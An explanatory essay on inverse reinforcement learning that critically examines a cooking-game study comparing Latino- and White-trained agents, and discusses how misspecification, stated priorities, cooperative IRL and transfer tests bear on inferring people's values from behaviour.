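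The team sorted the traces into four datasets. One contained all the Latino players' traces and another all the White players' traces. The other two combined players of both ethnicities, with every trace that ended on the bridge in one and every trace that ended in a pot in the other. Training on these last two datasets produced agents that always share and never share, respectively, which gave the researchers two extremes to compare the other agents against.

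A list of 18 numbers describes each moment of play:

- the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (two numbers each)
- the direction it is facing (four numbers)
- where it is, if anywhere, on the shortest path from the store to the stove with an onion in hand (four numbers)
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent has an onion, and whether the other chef has one (one number each)

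The researchers chose these features by judgement and adjusted them based on training results. The list omits both scores, the time left and the bot's call for help, all of which the players could see. Some players may have passed an onion only when asked, or only when they were ahead. Others may have passed one in the last seconds of the round, when it could no longer become soup and giving it away would not lower their score. The program cannot represent any of these patterns.

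A small neural network with a hidden layer of 200 units turns the 18 numbers into a reward. The team trained it with the deep maximum-entropy method of Wulfmeier and colleagues. To find the policy that each guessed reward function implies, they used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps by trial and error. They tuned the settings with population-based training. They judged each reward function by how closely the resulting agent's movements matched the players'.

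### The Sharing Ratio and the feature weights

To compare the four agents, Oliveira and colleagues defined a Sharing Ratio. They took routes that players had followed, some ending at the bridge and some at the pot, and scored each step with the agent's learned reward function. They rescaled the rewards so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1, and averaged them over the n steps of the route:

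average reward = (1/n) × Σ norm(r(t))

Sharing Ratio = average reward on the sharing route / average reward on the cooking route

Suppose the three steps of a sharing route score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.4, and the four steps of a cooking route average 0.6. The Sharing Ratio is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A higher ratio means the learned reward function scores sharing higher relative to cooking.

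The always-sharing agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the never-sharing agent. Even the never-sharing agent's ratio was above zero, because both kinds of route start at the onion store and involve carrying an onion, and a reward function trained only on cooking rewards those steps on either route.

The ratio describes a reward function, not the number of onions an agent gave away. The University of Washington release says that the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions" when it played, but the published results for the original kitchen are ratios, with no count of onions. A supplement shows one route from each group's agent, in which the Latino-trained agent leaves its onion on the bridge and the White-trained agent takes its onion to the stove. One route each can't show how often either agent does so. The ratio is also an average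 per step, while an agent chooses its actions by the total reward it expects, so a longer walk can change what the agent does without changing the ratio.

The reward functions that the networks learned for both groups put a high value on having onions in the pot, which is the explicit aim of the game. The Latino group's function put a higher value than the White group's on an onion lying on the bridge and on the other chef holding an onion. The researchers give figures for the other chef holding an onion, scaled so that onions in the pot count as 1. They reused these figures in the donation task, where they also list values for the two extreme agents.

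| Agent | Traces it learned from | Other chef has an onion | Onions in own pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shares | All that ended in a pot | 0 | 1 |
| White-trained | All by White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino-trained | All by Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Always shares | All that ended on the bridge | 1 | 1 |

The value for the Latino-trained agent is more than three times that for the White-trained one, though Latino players shared only 1.7 times as much. Behaviour is not proportional to reward, so the table does not show that Latino players care three times as much about the other chef. The equal values for the two features in the last row are also odd. They suggest an agent that is indifferent between its own pot and the other chef's needs, yet its training data contained no onion that went into the pot. Since the network has a hidden layer, the reward for one feature can depend on the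 others, so a single number per feature is a summary of what the network does.

### What the agents add to the averages

A reward function fitted to a group's average behaviour should reproduce that average. Training adjusts the rewards until the agent goes to the bridge about as often as the players did. If Latino players went there more often and an agent trained on their play did not, the training would have failed.

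So the order of the four agents is mostly a check that the method works on human play. That check has some value because earlier tests of deep maximum-entropy IRL, such as the grid worlds of Wulfmeier and colleagues, used computer-generated demonstrations. Here the data came from 300 people who played for a minute each and put five out of six onions into their own pots, so a cruder reward function might have missed the difference between the groups.

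However, the order of the agents is not independent evidence that a cultural value produced the difference. Any division of the players that gives two different averages should produce two agents that differ in the same direction. The researchers could have divided the players by recruitment platform, age or gender (on which the two ethnic groups were unevenly matched) and, if the averages differed, presented the result in the same kind of chart. The evidence for a cultural difference comes entirely from the human data, and training the agents can't strengthen it.

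A comparison with random groups would have made the chart more informative. The researchers could have randomly split the 300 players into groups of 190 and 110, trained an agent on each, and repeated this many times to see how much the Sharing Ratios differ by chance. The human result already shows that a random split would seldom produce so large a gap in behaviour. But training adds its own randomness, because reinforcement learning explores partly at random and a network's final weights can depend on its initial ones. Oliveira and colleagues trained one reward function for each dataset and report no random splits, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 would remain in a second run.

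They anticipate the objection that imitation would have given the same result. Part of their reply is that a learned reward function, unlike a stored average, can guide an agent in new situations, which they tested in six rearranged kitchens and in the donation task. The argument is sound but limited, and it makes the study depend more on those further tests than on the original kitchen.

People can also inspect a reward function built on named features. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that users and administrators could check the values periodically as a system keeps learning in a community, or review them after something goes wrong. This could also help with a risk they raise, that such a system might absorb a group's prejudices along with its generosity, because someone could spot a large value on an objectionable feature. But people can check only the features that someone thought to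 include, and the researchers wrote these for one kitchen.

Even a feature with a clear name can leave the motive open. The value of 0.27 on "other agent has onion" might reflect kindness. It might equally reflect fairness, since the left-hand chef has the better kitchen through no merit of their own, and Oliveira and colleagues say they expect the learned rewards to capture some of this as well. Or it might reflect a habit of treating an exclamation mark as a request. Any of the three would lead the player to send the same onions across the bridge.

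## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

The player who gave away 16 onions in 100 appeared to value giving at 0.17, but that figure rested on setting β, the player's reliability, to 2. The record of onions doesn't contain β. Since the odds of giving are exp(β(w − 1)), the same record implies

w = 1 − 1.658/β,

and each assumption about reliability yields a different value.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth one unit more | Gifts in 100 if giving were worth nothing | Inferred w |
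|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 88% | 12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 0.59 |

A player with β = 1 makes mistakes often, so the model would predict 27 accidental gifts even if the player saw no value in giving. A player who gave only 16 must therefore have been avoiding it, and w is negative. A player with β = 4 would give away only two onions by accident, so the model can account for the other 14 only if giving is worth more than half as much as cooking.

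Carelessness can also look like generosity when a program compares people. A second player with the same w of 0.17 but a β of 1.4, perhaps because the controls are new to them, gives away 24 onions in 100. Two groups could share at different rates for the same reason, even if they valued giving equally.

Whether a wrong β does any harm depends on what the program has to decide. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program that assumes noisy choice and gets only β wrong will still rank every policy in the right order for the environment it observed. In the table, cooking beats giving in every row, by 1.66, 0.83 or 0.41, so a policy that gives away fewer onions always ranks higher, and a wrong β changes only the size of the gap. The theorem doesn't cover choices the player never faced, such as whether to give the onion away or let it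 rot, which is worth 0, if the stove breaks. With w at −0.66 the player would rather let it rot, and with w at 0.59 would rather give it away.

### Splitting behaviour into aims and errors

β is a crude description of how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a much broader one. They call it a planner, and it includes all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If R is the person's reward function and p is the planner, then the person's policy is

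π = p(R).

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. A cook who makes soup all evening may want soup and be good at getting it. The cook may instead want nothing, and have a planner that produces these movements whatever the reward. Or the cook may receive a reward of 1 for each movement they make and 0 for any other, and choose whichever movement gives the highest immediate reward. The cook may also hate all these movements and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

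An explanation of this last kind also fits the onion player. In it, the player would prefer to give the onions away but usually cooks them by mistake. Both rewards have their signs reversed, so cooking is worth −1 and giving −0.17, and β is −2, which makes the player tend to pick the worse option. The odds of giving are then exp(−2 × (−0.17 + 1)), or 0.19 again.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can output the observed policy whatever the reward function is. So whatever a machine does when it acts on the inferred reward, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

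Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that this rule doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs very little extra code to produce the policy. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. Each of the three odd explanations of the cook adds only a line or two of code to the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

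A separate difficulty is that the correct explanation, whatever it is, has a perverse twin that fits the same behaviour with exactly the opposite values. The twin is about equally simple, because reversing the reward function and its planner takes only two minus signs.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. The results also hold if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

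Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. They argue that human errors are too irregular to describe simply. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include that difference and thousands like it. The argument is plausible, and if it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanation. But the case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the perverse twin is enough to show that simplicity can't select the right explanation.

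People often agree about what others want, even though the same behaviour fits many different values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his manner that he has the tens. Winning the pot has a positive reward for her in the first case and a negative one in the second. A friend could work out which motive she has by watching a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly when she knows them.

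They call such assumptions normative, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One example is setting β to 2, and another is assuming that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures, which lets a program interpret the gambler's nightly visits to the slot machine as giving in to temptation. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

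So the theorem allows values to be learned from behaviour if somebody supplies assumptions about how people err. Those assumptions can be modest, but they can't come from the same behaviour, and they may determine which values are inferred. For example, a programmer who builds in the assumption that people overvalue immediate pleasure has largely determined the result for the gambler.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

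Even a careful designer will get some of these assumptions slightly wrong. It helps to begin with the case where everything is right, because some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose a designer adds 4.5 points for stepping onto a red tile and takes away 5 for stepping off it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 5 on the next step is worth −4.5 now, so the two changes cancel out and nobody has a reason to walk differently. The general form of this adjustment, known as potential shaping, is

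R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns any number to each state. A designer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of a risky action, as long as the average stays the same.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), unlimited data would leave only these two adjustments undecided if people choose noisily and the program has the right model of them. The reward function can therefore never be fully identified, but neither adjustment changes how any two policies compare, so the remaining uncertainty is harmless at least until the environment changes. A program that assumes people choose perfectly can determine less about the reward function, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

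The results change when the model of the person is wrong. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate showed that a program using the noisy-choice model can still rank policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. If the program only has to find the best policy, the model can be wrong in many more ways, provided that people still take the best action in each state more often than any other. The gambler does not meet even this weaker condition. The assumption of perfect choice has to be exactly right for either purpose.

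That analysis counted a learned reward function as either right or wrong. The 2024 paper measures how wrong it is on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, two reward functions rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if a program uses the wrong discount factor, however small the error, the reward function it learns is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

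They explain the result with a three-state environment, which is easy to illustrate with numbers. A commuter can go straight home, which is worth 8, or stop at a shop first. The stop itself is worth 0, and getting home with groceries is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shop trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the commuter usually stops. Suppose a program observes the commuter but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. To match the behaviour, it needs rewards that make the shop trip worth 9 at that discount factor. One solution is to value the stop at 187 and the journey home from it at −200, since 187 − 0.89 × 200 = 9. These rewards fit the commuter's behaviour perfectly, but at the commuter's real discount factor they make the shop trip worth only 187 − 0.9 × 200 = 7, which is less than 8. A machine that used them to plan for the commuter would send the commuter straight home.

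An observer's mistakes about how the world works have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which each move sometimes slips diagonally, and two reward functions that are identical when moves slip. If moves don't slip, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. An observer who watches a person on the slippery grid, but believes it isn't slippery, can't tell which of the two reward functions the person has.

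Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead to wrong conclusions about a person's values. If a person is almost indifferent between two options, a few extra choices either way will reverse the inferred preference. A program might ignore such weak preferences, but the problem remains when all the reward functions under consideration have the same overall size. Skalse and Abate proved that it affects every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the noisy-choice model.

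These results all describe the worst case. No sensible person would infer rewards of 187 and −200 from watching the commuter, and neither would a program that preferred small rewards. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme the rewards have to be for the machine to give bad advice. With an error of 0.01, the journey home from the shop must be worth less than −100, and with an error of 0.001, less than −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the permitted reward functions may avoid some of their results, but the designer then has to be sure that the person's real reward function is among those left, which is another assumption that can't be derived from behaviour.

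### When better models give better answers

Hong and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion, though their first result was as discouraging as any of those above. They showed that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is always some very small difference between the person and the program's model that causes a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their construction is contrived, because it gives the person a bias at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data and nowhere else.

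They then looked for conditions that would rule this out. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̂ the program's estimate of them. Let D be the difference between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts, averaged over the states the person visits. (They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another.) Their main theorem is that on average

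‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

The constant c describes how quickly the fit to each choice gets worse as the reward numbers move away from their best values. The theorem needs c to be greater than zero everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the values. The error stays limited in the case of the onion player. If the player's real β is 2.2 and the program assumes 2, the program infers a w of 0.17 when the true value is 0.25.

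Hong and colleagues first tested the prediction on simulated people. In small grid worlds, an agent could settle for a nearby reward or take a longer route past lava to a larger one, and 30 percent of its moves went astray at random. The simulated people either underestimated this randomness or cared too little about later rewards. With either bias, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in a version of the game Lunar Lander, in which the program had to infer where a spacecraft's pilot was trying to land.

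Ten human players then tried the lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were experts would misjudge the landing pad's position. As the researchers moved the program's model from an expert pilot towards these players, its estimate of the position improved steadily. But they did this by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour, so every change made the model more like the players. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model and leaves another can't be sure that the estimate will improve. The position of a landing pad is also much simpler to infer than a person's values.

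The two groups appear to contradict each other most sharply on the discount factor. Skalse and Abate say that no error in it is safe, while Hong and colleagues prove that the harm is at most proportional to the error. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the commuter's strange alternative. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward numbers, because two sets of very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. And they point out that Hong and colleagues, who give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, leave open whether it usually holds.

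The guarantee is also loose. For the commuter, with two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the formula allows a D of up to 36. A model that far off could give almost zero probability to something the person does every day.

Both results can be true. If a program estimates only a few well-chosen numbers, such as how much a player values giving, a more accurate model of human psychology should improve its estimates. But it may not help a program that searches through every reward function a large neural network can represent, unless the designers restrict the search in some other way.

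### What people report about their own priorities

If actions leave values uncertain, researchers can ask people what they value. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) introduced Re³Culture, a large dataset for comparing such statements with other evidence. They recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with more than 150 from each. To decide who belonged to a community, they considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and self-described identity together. They also sought a range of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups.

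Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires. One measures ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as conformity and self-direction, and the other measures cultural dimensions proposed by Geert Hofstede. They then chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people should behave, in order of importance. Next they picked a concrete question that someone might ask a chatbot. A language model had screened the questions, and participants could use one only if they rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They selected the values relevant to the question, ranked them, wrote an answer guided by that ranking, and listed answers they would consider inappropriate.

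Everyone did this twice, once for what they personally thought and once for what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Collecting both sets separates personal values from community norms, which a record of behaviour usually mixes together. The dataset contains more than 20,000 principles and answers to more than 6,000 questions.

Chatbot developers collect people's comparisons of answers. To study the reasons behind such comparisons, Yao and colleagues used PRISM, an existing collection of conversations whose participants had explained their preferences in their own words. They kept only conversations about values or controversial subjects, yet only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 percent, factual accuracy in 29.5 percent and fluency in 17.4 percent. The share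 mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two answers diverged in the values they expressed. It was 5.7 percent for the most similar quarter of the pairs, 15.5 percent for the next, and 13.9 and 10.4 percent for the last two.

These figures count what people wrote, as sorted by a language model, so they don't measure how much values influenced the choice. Someone may call an answer helpful because it agrees with them. A program trained on the preferences can't separate an answer's quality from its values either, and it would treat a vote for a well-written answer as a vote for the values in it.

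Similar answers can also rest on different priorities. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first ranked accuracy and verifiability highest, while the second was concerned with social harm, public safety and order. Yao and colleagues found such pairs by searching for answers that were close in meaning but far apart in values. Their examples show that this happens, but not how often. The difference would matter if a company published something true that was likely to cause unrest.

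The questionnaires poorly predicted how participants ranked values in particular situations. For each situation, the researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently and checked whether the participant's own questionnaire put them in the same order. It did about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other people's questionnaires matched the rankings less often the more they differed from the participant's own, so the questionnaires do measure something. The method may explain part of the weak result, because the researchers used a language model to translate the values participants named into Schwartz's ten.

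Priorities also depended on the topic. On questions of law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, the order reversed (0.115 against 0.361). A person can follow the rules at a tax office and ignore relatives' advice about marriage without being inconsistent, but under a reward function with one fixed weight for each value, one of these choices would have to count as an error.

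Differences within the communities were almost as large as differences between them. On the Schwartz questionnaire, demographic groups within the same community were 0.306 apart on average, while the communities themselves were 0.354 apart. Small groups have noisier averages, which exaggerates these distances, but the demographic groups also represented their communities less well than random samples did. When the researchers had language models play members of each community, the models' answers varied too little. The answers were generally closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants wanted for themselves, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older people.

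The communities also differed slightly in which situations they thought revealed their values. Singaporean participants chose questions about religion roughly two percentage points more often than the four-community average, and Chinese participants chose questions about family 1.3 points more often.

### Whether asking solves the problem

Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people for their priorities explicitly instead of inferring them from preferences or final answers. Their main evidence is that a language model judged 95.3 percent of participants' answers to match the values they had listed. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the match fell to 84.5 percent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants were told to rank their values first and then write an answer guided by the ranking, so the two were bound to agree most of the time. Most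 answers also reveal little about which value the participant ranked first, since they still matched after the swap.

Nobody checked the rankings against the participants' behaviour. A person can sincerely put family first in a questionnaire and still seldom visit their parents. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the differences between cultures, because participants could use only questions on which they thought their own culture differed.

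Older evidence suggests that people's reports about themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other answer. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

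In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a stated priority is a form of behaviour. Someone may write "honesty first" because they mean it or because they want to make a good impression. Taking the answer at face value assumes that people report their values roughly correctly. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann argue is needed, and it is often reasonable, particularly where actions are hard to interpret. The gambler who says he wants to stop has told the program something that it would not learn from watching him play for years. The assumption looks less safe for the housemate who praises sharing but hides her olive oil.

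Re³Culture makes a good case that preferences between finished answers are a poor record of values, and that general questionnaires reveal little about what people value in particular situations. Its evidence that explicit rankings are a good record is much weaker. A study that collected such rankings and then observed the same people making choices that required them to give something up would be a better test, and it would also show where the rankings and choices differ.

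### A machine that people know is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Both know that this is the situation, so the person has a reason to teach, and the machine has a reason to interpret the person's actions as teaching.

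Suppose a player handles two onions while a machine watches, and the machine then takes over. It can cook 40 onions, give away 40, or do 25 of each. Splitting the work gets more done because the machine doesn't have to queue for the stove. For this player, cooking an onion is worth 1 and giving one away is worth 0.9. The three options are worth 40, 36 and 47.5 to the player, who would therefore like the machine to split the work.

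A player who thinks only of the two onions in hand will cook both, because that is worth 2, while cooking one and giving the other away is worth 1.9. If the machine's only information is that giving is worth between 0 and 1, its best estimate is 0.5. At that estimate, splitting the work is worth 37.5, so the machine instead cooks 40 onions, which are worth 40. But a player who knows that the machine is learning can cook one onion and give the other away. The player loses 0.1 by doing this, but gains 7.5 because the machine then splits the work.

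The machine also has to interpret the demonstration correctly. If it assumed that the person chose perfectly and wasn't teaching, it would infer from the split that giving and cooking were worth exactly the same. A machine that accounts for the teaching can infer that the split is worth choosing for anyone who values giving at between about 0.62 and 1.63, a range that includes the true value.

This depends on both sides having the same understanding. If the player doesn't know that the machine is learning and cooks both onions out of habit, a machine that assumes the player is teaching will infer that giving is worth less than 0.62. Cooperative IRL still relies on a behavioural model, which can be wrong.

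Because the machine is uncertain about the reward, it can also gain from asking the player. After it has seen an unsuspecting player cook both onions, its best plan is worth 40. If it could find out the exact value of giving first, it would split the work whenever that value was above 0.6, and its plans would be worth 42 on average. A question is therefore worthwhile if it causes the player less than two onions' worth of trouble. If no answer could change its plan, the machine has no reason to ask.

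The machine can also ask by offering the player a real choice. For the player who gave away 16 onions in 100, another hundred choices between cooking and giving would not settle whether β is 1, 2 or 4. The machine could instead turn off the stove and see whether the player gives an onion away or lets it rot. The model predicts that the player would give away about three of ten such onions if β is 1, six if it is 2 and nine if it is 4. The player doesn't need to describe their own values accurately. But the machine has to assume that a rotten onion is worth nothing to the player, which may be wrong. Somebody who hates waste would give away all ten without caring who received them.

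## Whether learned values carry over to new situations

Suppose two programs observe a tenant who buys milk for an elderly neighbour every Friday. One learns to buy milk on Fridays, while the other learns that the tenant wants the neighbour to have something for breakfast. They behave identically until the shop runs out of milk, when the first buys nothing and the second buys yoghurt.

A habit and a value can produce the same observed behaviour, and only a situation outside those observations can tell them apart. The main test of whether a program has learned a value is therefore transfer, which means acting suitably where nobody has shown it what to do. The test also needs a standard of what is suitable, because a program can apply its reward function consistently in a new situation and still do something that the people it learned from would never do. Buying yoghurt, for example, counts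 as a success only if the tenant would have wanted it.

Oliveira and colleagues ran two transfer tests on their cooking-game agents. In one they rearranged the kitchen, and in the other they replaced the onions with money.

### Six rearranged kitchens

The researchers moved the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters to make six new kitchens. The walk to share an onion is shorter than the walk to cook it in three kitchens, longer in two and about the same in one. The researchers reused the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training. In all six kitchens, the Latino-trained agent had a higher Sharing Ratio (the score its reward function gives to sharing routes, relative to cooking routes) than the White-trained agent. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the three kitchens where sharing was the shorter walk.

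The two agents stayed in the same order when the furniture was moved, which rules out one kind of failure. The reward network's inputs include the agent's position relative to the stove, the store and the bridge, so it might have learned to reward particular squares of the original kitchen, and moving the furniture could then have changed the order. But the same function scores the routes in every kitchen, and a function that gives more credit for an onion on the bridge will probably do so wherever the bridge stands. Oliveira and colleagues also don't say which routes they scored in kitchens where nobody had played.

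Two comparisons would have made the test stronger. The study's main argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better, but it doesn't report testing a behaviour-cloning program with the same inputs. Such a program might also have worked with the new furniture. The researchers could also have asked people to play in the new kitchens. If players value giving at some fixed amount, they should share less where sharing takes more steps, and the learned reward function predicts how much less.

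### From onions to money

In the donation task, the trained agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have an expense of 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the trained agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. At each step, the trained agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

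The other agent is designed to earn less than it spends. On average it spends 1.2 units a step and earns 0.25. The trained agent also spends 1.2 but earns 1.25, so it roughly breaks even and has little to give away in the long run.

To get from onions to money, the researchers replaced two features of the kitchen with more general ones. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the weights from the kitchen, so every agent gives its own resource a weight of 1, and only the weight w on the other agent's resource differs. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The reward at each step is then

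r = (1 if I have money) + w × (1 if the other has money) − (1 if I have none).

These weights determine how much risk an agent will accept in order to give. Suppose the other agent will have nothing at this step unless it gets a donation. Donating gains the donor w, but creates a probability p that the donor will later spend a step with no money because it gave that unit away. That would reduce its reward by 2, since it would lose its own reward of 1 and receive a penalty of 1. Ignoring discounting and any later effects, donating is worthwhile when p is less than w/2.

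| Agent | w | Highest risk of running out worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 | 0% |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Always shares | 1 | 50% |

The agents learned to play over 100,000 practice episodes using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value Q\* of each action in each state. They could see both balances but not how long remained until payday, so they had to judge the risk from the money in hand. As expected from the table, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other agent had run out of money. The Latino-trained agent still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the probability of the larger expense.

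It would have been surprising if the order had changed. The only thing that differs between the two agents is w. For any policy, let A be the expected total reward from the agent's own balance, and let B be the expected total time for which the other agent has money, both discounted. If policy 1 is best for w = 0.08 and policy 2 is best for w = 0.27, then

A₁ + 0.08B₁ ≥ A₂ + 0.08B₂

A₂ + 0.27B₂ ≥ A₁ + 0.27B₁.

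Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves 0.19(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0. So the agent with the larger weight must keep the other agent supplied with money for at least as long, which it can only do by donating. The two weights the researchers carried over therefore almost entirely determined which agent would be more generous.

How much the agents give depends partly on choices the players did not make. If the penalty for running out of money were 9 instead of 1, the Latino-trained agent would accept a risk of only 2.7 percent. The features also record only whether an agent has any money, so a balance of 12 is worth no more than a balance of 1, and the agent loses almost nothing by giving away spare money. In the kitchen, by contrast, every onion a player shared took time they could have spent making soup.

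The match between features is also debatable. The kitchen game had a feature called "agent has onion", which seems a more literal counterpart of "I have the resource" than onions in a pot. Choosing it could have changed the relative weights. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the features by hand and that hand-made features can introduce bias. It would be much harder for a program to work out for itself that money in this game is like onions in the other, and they leave that problem to future research.

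The main limitation is that no people played the donation game. The abstract reports that an agent can "generalize to new scenarios requiring altruistic judgments", but nobody knows whether Latino participants would donate more than White participants in it, or how much either group would give. Oliveira and colleagues propose running that experiment, and accept that the agents would be "culturally misaligned" if people behaved differently from them. There is some reason to doubt that Latino participants would donate more, because the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant by the third round of the original game.

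### One sentence that changed a game

The Maasai finding that Oliveira and colleagues cite shows how a value learned in one setting can mislead in another. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes an experiment with Maasai men in north central Kenya. Two men, who did not know each other's identities, each received 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first man gave some amount to the second, Cronk tripled it, and the second man then decided how much to return.

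Fifty pairs played, and half of them heard one extra sentence in the instructions: "This is an osotua game." Osotua means "umbilical cord", and Maasai use the word for a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. The ten men Cronk interviewed said that partners ask only for what they need and give only what the other needs. A gift creates no debt, and one partner may do all the helping for years.

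The men who heard the sentence gave less. First players gave 31 percent of their money on average, compared with 38 percent in the ordinary game, and second players returned 26 percent of what they had, compared with 33 percent. First players also expected less back, 64 shillings instead of 90. With only 25 pairs in each condition, the evidence is modest. The difference in first players' gifts was not statistically significant on its own, and Cronk tested only for differences in the expected direction.

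In the ordinary game, men who gave more expected more in return, as an investor would. In the osotua game, they did not reliably expect more, and second players returned a larger share to men who had given less. Cronk concludes that the smaller amounts do not indicate a lack of trust, because the men were responding to need rather than investing.

A program that described the game only by how many coins each player held would predict the same play in both versions, because the coins and the rules were identical. If it learned from the ordinary game, it would predict too much giving in the osotua game. If it learned from the osotua game, it might infer that Maasai men are ungenerous, when in fact they were following a demanding idea of what people owe each other. The donation task has a similar weakness, because an agent may represent a poor stranger's empty balance and a chef without an onion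 as the same feature, while people may see charity in the first case and a contest in the second.

### Rewards that agree in one world and disagree in another

Learned values can fail to carry over even if people's values stay the same. Suppose a waiter carries bowls of soup across a slippery floor and drops half of them. A program watches and infers that carrying a bowl is worth 5 on average, while leaving it in the kitchen is worth 0. One reward function that fits gives 10 for a bowl that arrives and 0 for one that falls. Another gives −10 for a bowl that arrives and 20 for one that falls, which also averages 5. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the floor stays slippery, so the program cannot tell them apart by watching the waiter under those conditions.

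After somebody dries the floor, nine bowls in ten arrive. Carrying a bowl is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the sensible reward function but 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7 under the perverse one, so a machine using the perverse function would leave the soup in the kitchen.

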